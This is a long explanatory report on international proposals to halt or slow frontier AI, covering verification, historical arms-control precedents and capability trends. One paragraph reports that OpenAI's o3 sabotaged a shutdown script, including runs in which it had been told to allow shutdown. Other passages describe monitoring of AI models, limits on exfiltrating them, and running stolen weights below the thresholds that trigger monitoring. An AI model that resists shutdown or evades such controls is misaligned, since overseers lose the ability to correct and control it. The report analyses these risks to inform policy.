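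Countries that refused to join would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. Members could run their AI chips under supervision, which would give reluctant governments a reason to join. If a country inside or outside the treaty tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They would have to explain publicly what they were attacking and what would make them stop, and they couldn't occupy territory. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

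The treaty would have no expiry date and contains no test that would end the halt automatically. The United States and China would both have to agree to lift the restrictions. In the commentary, MIRI suggests doing so once researchers have spent years solving problems in controlling AI, experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence, and governments have strong protections against misuse. MIRI also suggests that a single project, monitored by the whole world, might then continue development.

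### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A pauses AI development much later. The group set it out in July 2026 in *AI 2040*, a year-by-year story of what it thinks governments should do. In the story, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. Companies then keep building more capable models in monitored data centres, under a limit that both countries raise together. From 2035 to 2040 they pause at about the level of the most brilliant people and use those models to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

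Under the plan described in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through customer records and power use. They expect to find 98.5% of the existing chips and would move these to licensed data centres that both sides could audit. Unlike MIRI's treaty, Plan A has no single global regulator. Each government would regulate its own companies while the others watched, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the group. The monitoring hardware would initially cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

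Plan A would also make each side's chips vulnerable to the other. A government could hold switches that disabled its rival's computers. Alternatively, the United States might build data centres in Mongolia and China might build them in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's homeland. If the deal collapsed, both countries would lose the computing power they had added under it. MIRI mentions similar ideas but leaves them out of its treaty.

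MIRI would also ban the most dangerous research, while the AI Futures Project would publish it so that nobody could gain much from a secret discovery. Publishing avoids policing what scientists say to each other, but it gives every breakthrough to anyone with hidden chips. The contributor accepts that chips and methods will keep improving, and wants the countries to finish what they need to do within a decade or two.

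Building more capable models before pausing creates more work for inspectors. MIRI wants to stop before AI can automate its own development, because after that a country could make dangerous progress just by running the models it already had. Under Plan A those models would exist, perhaps billions of them, so inspectors would have to control what the models did as well as check that nobody was training a better one. The plan relies on data centres with internet connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, guards who search people for USB drives, and AI from rival companies and countries monitoring for suspicious behaviour.

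### What inspectors would miss

MIRI thinks the size and power use of a data centre with 100,000 H100s make it hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. It is unsure whether they could find one with 1,000. Finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

Small clusters could exceed the legal training limit by working together. On MIRI's assumptions, 16 H100s running for a year would perform about 5 × 10²³ operations. Twenty such clusters, with about $10 million worth of chips in total, could together reach 10²⁵, ten times the limit. This estimate ignores the efficiency they would lose by communicating over slow connections. The draft forbids linking small clusters to get round the rules and bans research that would make this easier, but enforcing the ban on linking would still require someone to detect it.

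Stolen models are even harder to detect, because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place. Running a model also takes much less hardware than training it. A model with a trillion parameters, or weights, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, and sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes. A thief could therefore run a very large model on a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring. The training limits would not prevent this, so security at the laboratories would have to prevent the theft.

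Even in a declared data centre, inspectors may not be able to tell what a model is being used for, because writing software for a bank looks much like writing software for the next generation of AI. When MIRI wrote its draft, it thought this mattered little, because in August 2025 existing models weren't obviously good enough to speed up AI research very much. Anthropic's account of its engineers' output in 2026 suggests that models now are good enough. A treaty signed today would therefore need stronger limits than the draft's on how people run existing models.

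How much a hidden project could achieve is very uncertain. The AI Futures Project gives a secret Chinese project less than a 10% chance of winning in its scenario, and concludes that China wouldn't find it worth trying. A reader replied on the group's blog that China would gain from the deal even if its secret project failed, because the deal would slow America down. But the deal would also slow China's declared projects, so it would benefit China only if China cared more about narrowing the gap with America than about what it gave up. The group acknowledges in *Additional research for Plan A* that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

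### Auditors now or better technology later

It is disputed whether countries could start checking each other immediately. The monitoring technology in Plan A would take one or two years to get ready. MIRI cites an estimate of two to five years for chips that could report on their own use and resist tampering by a capable government. Sceptics of an early slowdown point out that a state with physical control of a chip can fake the chip's usage reports by extracting its secret keys or flipping bits with a laser.

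AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that none of this technology is necessary, because the United States and China could put human inspectors inside each other's laboratories. The inspectors would walk around the offices and data centres, question staff, and have read-only access to messages, code, work logs and records of computer use. Most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, so much of the evidence exists. With AI to help them read it, inspectors could enforce rules that can't be enforced by counting chips, such as a ban on letting AI do AI research unsupervised or a limit on teaching models new skills.

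This would probably work well in a declared laboratory, because getting thousands of people to keep up a false story in their messages and code is much harder than faking the readings from a chip. But inspectors can only search the places they know about, so AI Frontiers also relies on chipmakers' sales records, satellite images and electricity data to reveal hidden data centres. MIRI and the AI Futures Project propose largely the same methods for finding them.

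The disagreement is mainly about secrecy. MIRI's draft also uses human inspectors at first, and MIRI believes the draft would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now. Better technology would let a country prove that it wasn't training a forbidden model without showing a rival its code. A government that waits for this technology can keep more secrets, but its rivals' models become harder to monitor in the meantime. According to the blogger hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, the AI Futures Project accepts that delays in verification research would make its plan riskier and more frantic, but still thinks the plan is the best available.

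Inspectors also need access that nobody can withdraw. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog noted that the evaluation group METR had employee-level access at Anthropic only because Anthropic allowed it. A company might cooperate until an audit could halt its training, then show inspectors less. Bank examiners avoid this problem because the law gives them access. A country can pass such a law for its own companies, but if it expels foreign inspectors, the other country can only treat the expulsion as a violation and respond.

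### How openness can make a country vulnerable

Even a government that intends to comply may refuse to let inspectors in. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Lamberth and Scharre quote, describe a trade-off. Each side needs to see enough to know that the other is complying, but "transparency might also reveal vulnerabilities" that an enemy could exploit in a war or a new arms race. Rivals who would both prefer a treaty can't have one unless some level of openness is high enough to expose cheating and low enough to be safe.

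In AI, few inspections may be both thorough enough to detect cheating and limited enough to protect secrets. An inspector who reads enough code to rule out forbidden research will also learn how the laboratory trains its models. AI Frontiers replies that states can already steal these secrets through hackers, bribed employees or compromised hardware, so inspection would reveal little that rivals couldn't get anyway. That is a fair answer for trade secrets, which companies protect badly, but it is less convincing for military work. If a laboratory helps its government find weaknesses in Chinese computer systems, a Chinese inspector who saw that work would learn which weaknesses to fix.

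MIRI's draft treaty would allow fewer foreign visitors and more automated monitoring at sensitive sites. That would make the treaty easier for armies and intelligence agencies to accept, but sensitive sites are also where a government would most want to hide a project.

The register of chips creates the same problem, because it would give the United States and China the location of every large cluster in the treaty. MIRI counts this as an advantage, because a country that knows its rivals can disable its chips is less likely to cheat. But in a war over something else, either government could use the register as a list of targets. Plan A's switches and foreign data centres expose a country even more, because an enemy could use them to cripple its economy on any pretext.

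### Dodge and Hochberg's case against arms control with China

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies, reject the whole approach. They argue that the United States and China compete because they want incompatible world orders, and that limiting one technology won't change that. They think China favours international rules because it is behind and would gain if everyone slowed down, and because it intends to cheat. In their view, China knows that American courts will make American companies obey the rules, while the Communist Party will let Chinese companies ignore them.

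They also think AI is the wrong kind of thing to count and cap like a weapon. The same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no change in it. In their view, countries compete through computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, none of which is suited to inspections or caps. They add that earlier arms treaties, from Versailles to those with the Soviet Union, restrained the democracies more than their enemies. Existing controls on AI already have gaps. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations have sought access to such chips through cloud services.

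Instead, they want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, software and talent, and to move as fast as they can. They cite estimates that the West's advantage in these inputs will take five to ten years to halve.

Dodge and Hochberg may be right about Chinese intentions, but the serious proposals already assume that both sides will try to cheat. *Introducing Plan A* describes a deal that should benefit each country even if the other defects as much as it can. The more important question is whether inspectors would catch a large violation, and here their two main claims are hard to reconcile. To keep chips out of China, American officials must know who makes them, who buys them and where they go, without China's help. A treaty would need the same information, but inspectors would be allowed into Chinese factories and data centres to collect it, so if tracking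 chips is hopeless, Dodge and Hochberg's own policy would fail too.

The leaks they describe do count against a treaty that has to begin by finding every existing chip. They are also right that China could gain from a tie. *Introducing Plan A* lists this among China's reasons to sign, and MIRI admits that its treaty would cede America's lead. To sign, an American government would have to value reducing the danger more than keeping the lead.

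Dodge and Hochberg report that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 test runs, and in 7 of 100 even when researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. They conclude that models may need to be treated as actors in their own right. Yet they recommend going as fast as possible, without explaining how a country would control systems that already resist shutdown.

### Koonin's three constraints

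The physicist Steven Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, agrees that AI is dangerous but thinks nobody can restrain its development worldwide. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) doesn't object to rules on how people use AI within a country, but he sees three obstacles to limiting frontier development.

One is verification. Nuclear inspectors can look for uranium, reactors and tremors from weapons tests. Biological weapons leave fewer traces, but DNA suppliers can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and a government planning an attack might reveal it by vaccinating its own people first. He argues that AI leaves no comparable traces. The methods are public, and a data centre that trains a language model differs only in degree from one that forecasts the weather. Anyone can copy a finished model in seconds. A determined developer needs only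 "a credit card and a cloud account", and could work from a bedroom.

Another obstacle is self-interest. Koonin compares limiting AI to cutting greenhouse gas emissions, where governments have signed repeated agreements and missed their targets because the costs were immediate and the benefits distant and shared. AI also brings military power, which makes cheating more tempting. Democracies would comply visibly, while authoritarian states could comply when it suited them, so a treaty would restrain the competitors of the countries that cause the most concern.

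The last obstacle is that AI is useful, so voters would miss it more than they miss nuclear weapons their country never built. A halt would require oncologists, farmers and teachers to give up better tools, and Koonin doubts that any government could resist their objections indefinitely. He wants governments to require openness from domestic laboratories, strengthen defences, keep the United States in the lead and sign narrow agreements on uses such as designing biological weapons. He also wants public money for research into how models work internally. If that research succeeded, inspectors might be able to limit dangerous abilities directly instead of relying on counts of operations.

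Koonin's argument about verification is strong if monitors can only watch from outside. His example is a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on rented computers. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each fragment of text, so 1.4 trillion fragments would require about 6 × 10²³ operations. That would take 14 months on 16 H100s, but only a week on 1,000 rented chips. Under MIRI's treaty, the 1,000 chips would be in a declared data centre, and the developer would need both countries' approval before starting. Inspectors there would see the code and data, so they could easily tell training from weather forecasting. Koonin is right that a treaty without such access couldn't work, and to worry about copied models and published methods.

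A country that exceeds its emissions target gets all the profit and a small share of the damage. A country that expected to lose control of a superintelligence would have much less reason to cheat on an AI halt, so the comparison holds only if governments expect to keep control.

In reply to his last point, supporters of a halt say that people would keep the AI they have. MIRI's treaty allows existing models and encourages research on particular uses, such as finding drugs and diagnosing disease. But people would still lose the benefits of better general models, and that loss would grow each year. Plan A addresses his point more fully, because its models keep improving until 2035 and everyone gets to use them. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. But keeping those voters' support this way requires building much more powerful systems and trusting that the controls will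 hold.

### Who would control the controllers

A government that can switch off data centres and decide what scientists may study has a lot of power. Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog raised this concern about much milder proposals, and one argued that officials had abused their emergency powers during the Covid pandemic. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A neglects how AI could strengthen the Communist Party's hold on China. He also argues that it assumes an American president can reorganise an industry at will, when Congress, the courts and data centre owners would all have a say.

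Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on their book's website, that states already ban dangerous technologies, such as chemical weapons, without becoming totalitarian. Their ban would apply to governments as well as companies. They argue that it needn't intrude on ordinary people now, because the most advanced AI still requires huge numbers of specialised chips, but that within ten years someone might be able to do important work on a laptop. MIRI warns in its draft that governments might then have to monitor consumers' computers, which it considers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. If they are right, a later halt would have to control more of people's lives.

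MIRI accepts that governments could misuse its treaty, but thinks the present course is more likely to end in tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology that exists. That is a good reason to prevent such a system, though a halt would still let governments use existing models for surveillance.

The limits on research would intrude more than the limits on chips. A company running a declared data centre would accept inspectors, as operators of nuclear power stations do. But the draft would also forbid people to teach, publish or fund prohibited work, with penalties severe enough to deter them. A 1946 American law treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional. AI research involves many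 more people and has many more peaceful uses than nuclear weapons research does.

Smaller countries would also complain that the Executive Council could amend the treaty by its own consensus, which would let the United States and China change the rules for every other member without asking them. MIRI would let the council grow and invite all members to a review conference every three years, but it wouldn't give them a vote. Having fewer vetoes would let the council act quickly if AI advanced suddenly, but it would also leave every other country dependent on two governments for its supply of AI chips.

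## What happened when states and scientists gave up other technologies?

In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons. This is Joy's favourite precedent, and one of the closest any great power has come to relinquishing a technology alone. The Soviet Union signed the treaty that followed, which banned the weapons everywhere, but secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

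### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon announced the end of the American biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969. By 1972 the government had destroyed its stockpiles in front of American and foreign reporters and was converting some of the laboratories to cancer research. The United States gave up little, because officials had concluded that the weapons were not militarily useful, and it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

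It is less clear how much Nixon's decision helped produce the treaty. According to the United Nations' disarmament office, UNODA, Britain had already proposed in 1968 that negotiators deal with biological weapons before chemical ones. The Soviet Union opposed this until 1971. On 5 August that year, it and the United States submitted identical drafts. Countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972. It took effect on 26 March 1975 and now has 187 members.

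Nixon's decision probably made agreement easier, because a country with no programme had little to lose by signing. It may also have weakened the treaty. The arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg notes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the American and Soviet drafts left out two parts of Britain's earlier version, on-site verification and a ban on research. A government that thought the weapons were of little use could more easily accept a ban it could not check. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

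At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme eventually involved 40 to 50 facilities, including standby plants that could have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year. Western governments knew little about it until the director of one of its main laboratories defected in October 1989. American and British leaders and officials then pressed the Soviet government to stop as many as fifteen times. Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about the programme, denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, but Russia has since gone back to denying it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

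The Soviet Union started its biological weapons programme in 1928, and by the late 1960s it was so unproductive that the military considered ending it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) credits its revival largely to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist with access to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up with Western genetics. He reportedly said that nobody at the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

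Nixon's decision may have encouraged Soviet officers who thought biological weapons were useless, but anyone who wanted a bigger programme could say that Nixon was lying. Soviet officials who toured a former American weapons laboratory in 1972 complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the American work continued.

After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the US Army had encouraged this belief by using a double agent to tell the Soviets that a secret American programme still existed. Officials at the White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg found no sign of them in Soviet Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992, so nobody knows whether they influenced the decision to expand.

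The United States was probably not much worse off for having stopped its biological weapons program. Soviet aircraft carrying biological weapons could not have reached the continental United States apart from Alaska, and Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile. Europe was in more danger, but an American arsenal might not have prevented the Soviet program from expanding, since supporters of the expansion justified it by claiming that the United States still had such an arsenal.

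Joy's worry that American research would end up arming others was well founded. Leitenberg writes that virtually every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the American programme before 1969. One Soviet bomblet closely resembled a declassified American design. Ending the programme left no new designs to copy, but the government went on releasing old ones. An AI laboratory that stopped training and then published its methods would make the same mistake.

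### Nuclear tests

The Soviet Union was the first to stop testing nuclear weapons. On 31 March 1958, days after finishing its largest test series so far, it announced a halt and called on the United States and Britain to join. In *Working with the Adversary*, McDonnell (2023) treats this as a pledge conditional on the other two also stopping.

Before they stopped testing, the three governments sent scientists to Geneva to work out whether anyone could detect a secret test. The scientists proposed 170 monitoring posts, which they thought could pick up atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90% of underground ones down to five kilotons. On 22 August President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the others did, with talks on a permanent ban to begin on 31 October. All three countries then hurried through more tests in September and October. The Soviet Union's own earlier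 halt had lasted only about six months.

The nuclear testing moratorium that followed lasted almost three years without a treaty or inspectors. American scientists secretly carried out experiments with tiny nuclear yields, which Eisenhower had approved because he didn't consider them weapons tests. France, which hadn't agreed to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

Military leaders in both countries wanted to resume testing. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the moratorium was delaying weapons development and endangering national security, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In May 1960 the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended hopes of an agreement at that month's summit in Paris. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. A large series of tests takes months to prepare,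 so the Soviet military must have been getting ready while its diplomats were still negotiating. The United States began testing underground two weeks later and in the atmosphere the following April. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

During these years the negotiators couldn't agree on inspections. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how the Americans first asked for about 20 visits a year to the sites of suspicious tremors, came down to eight or ten, and might have accepted five. The Soviets usually offered three, withdrew the offer in late 1961 and later hinted at two or three again. Part of the American case rested on new data, which turned out to be misleading, suggesting that underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet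 leader, had his own reason to refuse. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

The negotiators resolved the dispute over inspections by dropping underground tests from the ban. Other countries could detect explosions in the air, underwater or in space from a distance, so a ban on those needed no inspectors. Kennedy and the British prime minister had offered a ban on atmospheric tests without inspections in September 1961, but the Soviet Union refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. On 10 June 1963 Kennedy pledged not to test in the atmosphere as long as nobody else did, and on 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a limited ban. Negotiators in Moscow finished the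 text in 12 days, and ministers signed it on 5 August.

The talks were quick because they followed five years of argument and because neither side had to give up much. Both kept developing weapons through underground tests, which the treaty helped make routine. The superpowers stopped testing in the atmosphere, which reduced fallout, although France and China continued. A 2001 study by American health agencies tentatively estimated that fallout from tests in the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

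Neither superpower kept the treaty perfectly. American officials identified Soviet "technical violations", but the two governments had an understanding not to criticise each other publicly over possible breaches, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013). An American underground test in December 1970 leaked a radioactive cloud that rose 8,000 feet. Overlooking such lapses was sensible because no single leak could decide the arms race. Countries could safely be as forgiving about AI only if a small violation couldn't quickly lead to a decisive system.

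### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which researchers had recently learned to make by joining DNA from different organisms. These experiments would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, or insert genes from animal viruses into them. Much of this work used *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and the scientists feared that an altered strain might escape and spread cancer or some other disease.

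No government had asked the scientists to pause some of their recombinant DNA experiments. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped to invent the technique, so the leaders of the field were restricting their own work too. Researchers in other countries followed, and no violation of the pause came to light. The field was small and scientists made their names by publishing, so anyone who did a forbidden experiment would have had to disclose it to get credit.

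The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace it with safety rules. Researchers would match their precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment and use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory for riskier work. A few experiments would remain off limits. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into guidelines for the research it funded. The agency began to relax them within a few years, as evidence grew that most of the work was less dangerous than people had feared.

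The rules came under more strain once the research could make money. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing a group at Harvard to isolate the insulin gene. The California team used carrier DNA that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified as safe, then destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

The Soviet weapons programme was also pursuing genetic engineering, under a secret order from 1971. Scientists there didn't need to publish, so they had no reputation to lose by ignoring the pause.

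Berg and his colleagues asked for much less than a halt to frontier AI would require. In 1974, no company sold anything made with recombinant DNA. The pause covered only some experiments, and the scientists were already planning the conference that would decide what came next. An AI laboratory that stopped today would be holding back its main product, perhaps without knowing when it could resume.

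### Chemicals that damage the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, useful chemicals found in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden also restricted them. The bans cost little because manufacturers could use other propellants or a simple pump. But the largest European producers did much less, and the use of CFCs in other products kept growing. By the mid-1980s world production was rising again.

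The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 went further, requiring industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required a complete phase-out. By 1987 the American company DuPont, the largest producer, thought it could have substitutes ready within about five years if regulation created a market for them. It had little reason to invest in them while customers could still buy cheap CFCs from its competitors. The protocol created that market by restricting DuPont's competitors as well.

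The treaty also made it expensive to stay out. Members agreed to stop trading CFCs with non-members and to restrict imports of goods that contained them, so each country that joined left the rest with fewer customers. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that, because of these trade terms, once enough countries had joined, the others did better by joining too. That incentive is much closer to an assurance game than to a prisoner's dilemma. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid for their switch away from CFCs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations belonged.

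Some people evaded the limits on CFCs by smuggling them in the 1990s, after rich countries had stopped making them. In 2018 American scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The scientists didn't need permission to inspect factories, but noticing the rise and finding a source still took more than five years.

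Like this arrangement, MIRI's draft treaty would restrict trade with countries that refuse to join, in this case by cutting off their supply of chips, but it can't rely on substitutes for the technology being given up.

### How long agreements took

The table shows how long governments took to negotiate five agreements. The dates of signature and entry into force are official, but the dates of the first serious proposal are more a matter of judgement, because people had often suggested something similar before.

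| Agreement | First serious proposal | Signed or opened for signature | In force | Proposal to signature | Signature to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | April 1954: India calls for a halt to tests | 5 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 | 9 years | 2 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958: Ireland proposes stopping the spread of nuclear weapons | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | 10 years | 20 months |
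| Biological Weapons Convention | August 1968: Britain proposes a separate treaty | 10 April 1972 | 26 March 1975 | 4 years | 3 years |
| Montreal Protocol | 1983: Nordic countries propose controls on CFCs | 16 September 1987 | 1 January 1989 | 4 years | 15 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1972: the Soviet Union and its allies submit a draft | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | 21 years | 4 years |

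Inspections explain some of the differences in how long the treaties took to negotiate. Negotiators finished the biological convention fairly quickly after dropping on-site verification, and they finished the test ban within weeks of deciding they could do without on-site checks. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a permanent inspectorate that can visit commercial factories, took two decades and the end of the Cold War to agree. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took ten years, even though it could rely on an existing inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency.

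That treaty let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them, and they promised to pursue disarmament. The other members agreed not to build any and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty wasn't the only reason, since many countries also relied on an ally's weapons for protection.

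McDonnell thinks a less famous deal opened the way to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Between 1964 and 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how far NATO members could share control of nuclear weapons, on terms that kept West Germany from having its own. Neither superpower gained an advantage over the other, and both avoided something they feared. An agreement to keep frontier AI away from everyone except the United States and China might appeal to both governments for the same reason, but it wouldn't stop either of them from building a dangerous system.

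### The cases that left few records

Famous cases like these may give a misleading idea of how often restraint works. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, argues that people underestimate how often it does, because a weapon that nobody built leaves little behind except a few documents. He has collected a long list of technologies that governments delayed or abandoned. He finds that states gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. The United States abandoned nuclear-powered aircraft, and the physicist Edward Teller's proposed bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, never got past the planning stage.

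Maas accepts that the reasons are often hard to separate. Some projects ended because they cost too much or seemed unlikely to work, and others because of rivalry between officials. In the early 1990s the American military research agency DARPA cancelled a ten-year effort to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. Cancelling a disappointing project hardly counts as restraint, and we can learn little from it about whether a government would abandon one that worked.

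His list shows that competition doesn't force states to build every weapon they can imagine, but it doesn't show how likely they are to hold back. Estimating that would require counting all the technologies that people considered dangerous and developed anyway. Some of the successes may also look worse when more archives open. In 1988 a historian could easily have listed the biological weapons ban as a success, since the Soviet defector had not yet come forward.

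Maas also finds that countries could hold back alone more easily when a project needed many years of work before it produced anything useful, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Most of these conditions fit AI poorly, because it earns money at every stage and has several competing developers. Public dislike could become more important, but Maas thinks it has been weaker for AI than for some technologies that countries abandoned.

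### What carries over to AI

Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that aren't especially valuable. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, but governments banned chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones because nuclear weapons are much more useful to them. Frontier AI is valuable to armies and also brings in tens of billions of dollars a year. None of the technologies in these cases combined military and commercial value on that scale. A government would therefore need a much stronger reason to give up AI, such as a belief that it could not control what it built.

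McDonnell concludes that rivals are more likely to cooperate on nuclear risks when neither expects to gain an advantage over the other, when leaders will give up short-term benefits to avoid a distant threat, and when cheating is hard to hide. The United States and China care a great deal about who is ahead in AI. But leaders who expect superintelligence within a few years don't need to think decades ahead to fear it, because the danger would arrive while they were still in office.

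The small number of frontier AI developers is more encouraging. Three governments were enough to negotiate the nuclear test ban, which was worth having even though France and China stayed out. For AI, this advantage would last only until other countries caught up, and a latecomer that built an uncontrollable system would do far more harm than France's nuclear tests did.

Verifying an AI halt would be harder than detecting an atmospheric nuclear test but easier than finding a germ laboratory, because data centres are so large. Relying on what outsiders can see is still risky. Despite the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviets hid much of their programme inside an agency that looked civilian. American laboratories also had trouble proving that they had stopped weapons work. Rivals would have even more reason to doubt an AI company that halted frontier training, because it would keep its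 data centres running to serve customers.

A treaty can also ban the wrong thing. Before the First World War, European powers outlawed poison gas released from projectiles. When Germany first used chlorine on a large scale, at Ypres in 1915, it released the gas from canisters on the ground, which Lamberth and Scharre note was technically allowed. Similarly, better training methods could let developers build more capable models without exceeding a cap on operations.

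Several of these agreements were much easier to accept because substitutes were available. The United States had nuclear weapons when it gave up biological ones, the superpowers could still test nuclear weapons underground, and refrigerator makers could buy other coolants. For AI, the nearest equivalents are the existing models and specialised systems that MIRI's draft would allow. They would be a poor substitute for a general system that could do most office work or plan a war, which are the uses companies and armies are competing for.

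## Can an agreement be reached before the systems it would limit arrive?

*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, a 2012 paper by the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt that Sotala and Yampolskiy surveyed, argued that governments were unlikely to ban artificial general intelligence in time. Goertzel and Pitt expected governments to take little interest until some striking achievement persuaded the public that such machines were close. They called this an "AGI Sputnik" moment, after the Soviet satellite that surprised the world in 1957. But the same achievement would show everyone how useful the technology was, and countries that pressed ahead would gain on those that held back. Slow diplomatic negotiations would therefore begin just as the technology was advancing fastest.

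Goertzel and Pitt thought governments might have time to set up treaties like those for nuclear weapons only if a severe technical obstacle stalled progress after the Sputnik moment. They didn't count on such a delay, and looked instead for ways to make AGI friendly.

Amodei made a similar complaint in June 2026, comparing AI and politics to the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings* trying to rouse Treebeard, a talking tree who takes a day to say hello.

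### How fast AI is advancing

In November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every 3.6 months. METR measures the length of its tasks, most of which involve software, by how long they take a skilled person. It then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025. According to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), the best public models have now reached 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

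Three years would be a quick negotiation by the standards of earlier arms treaties. At METR's rate, the length of the tasks models can manage would double ten times in that period, a 1,024-fold increase. If the trend held, models that could manage 27-hour tasks when the talks opened would be managing tasks of about 27,600 hours when the talks closed, or nearly 14 years of one person's full-time work.

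The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. An increase from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months means a doubling every 4.2 months, although the comparison is rough because the tasks changed. METR's first estimate, published in March 2025 and based on six years of models, was about seven months.

| Doubling time | Growth over three years | What 27 hours would become |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1,024-fold | About 14 years of work |
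| 4.2 months | About 380-fold | About 5 years of work |
| 7 months | About 35-fold | About 6 months of work |

The trend might not last. Models have gone through fewer than five doublings since March 2025, and the calculation assumes ten more. Each new generation has needed more chips and more money, and investors could stop providing that money. Long tasks also tend to involve judgement, other people and results that nobody can check quickly, so progress on them may be slower than on programming problems. METR will find it harder to tell whether the trend is continuing, because timing a person on a 1,000-hour task takes half a year.

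Progress could also speed up. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. If he is right, the 3.6-month figure may be too high.

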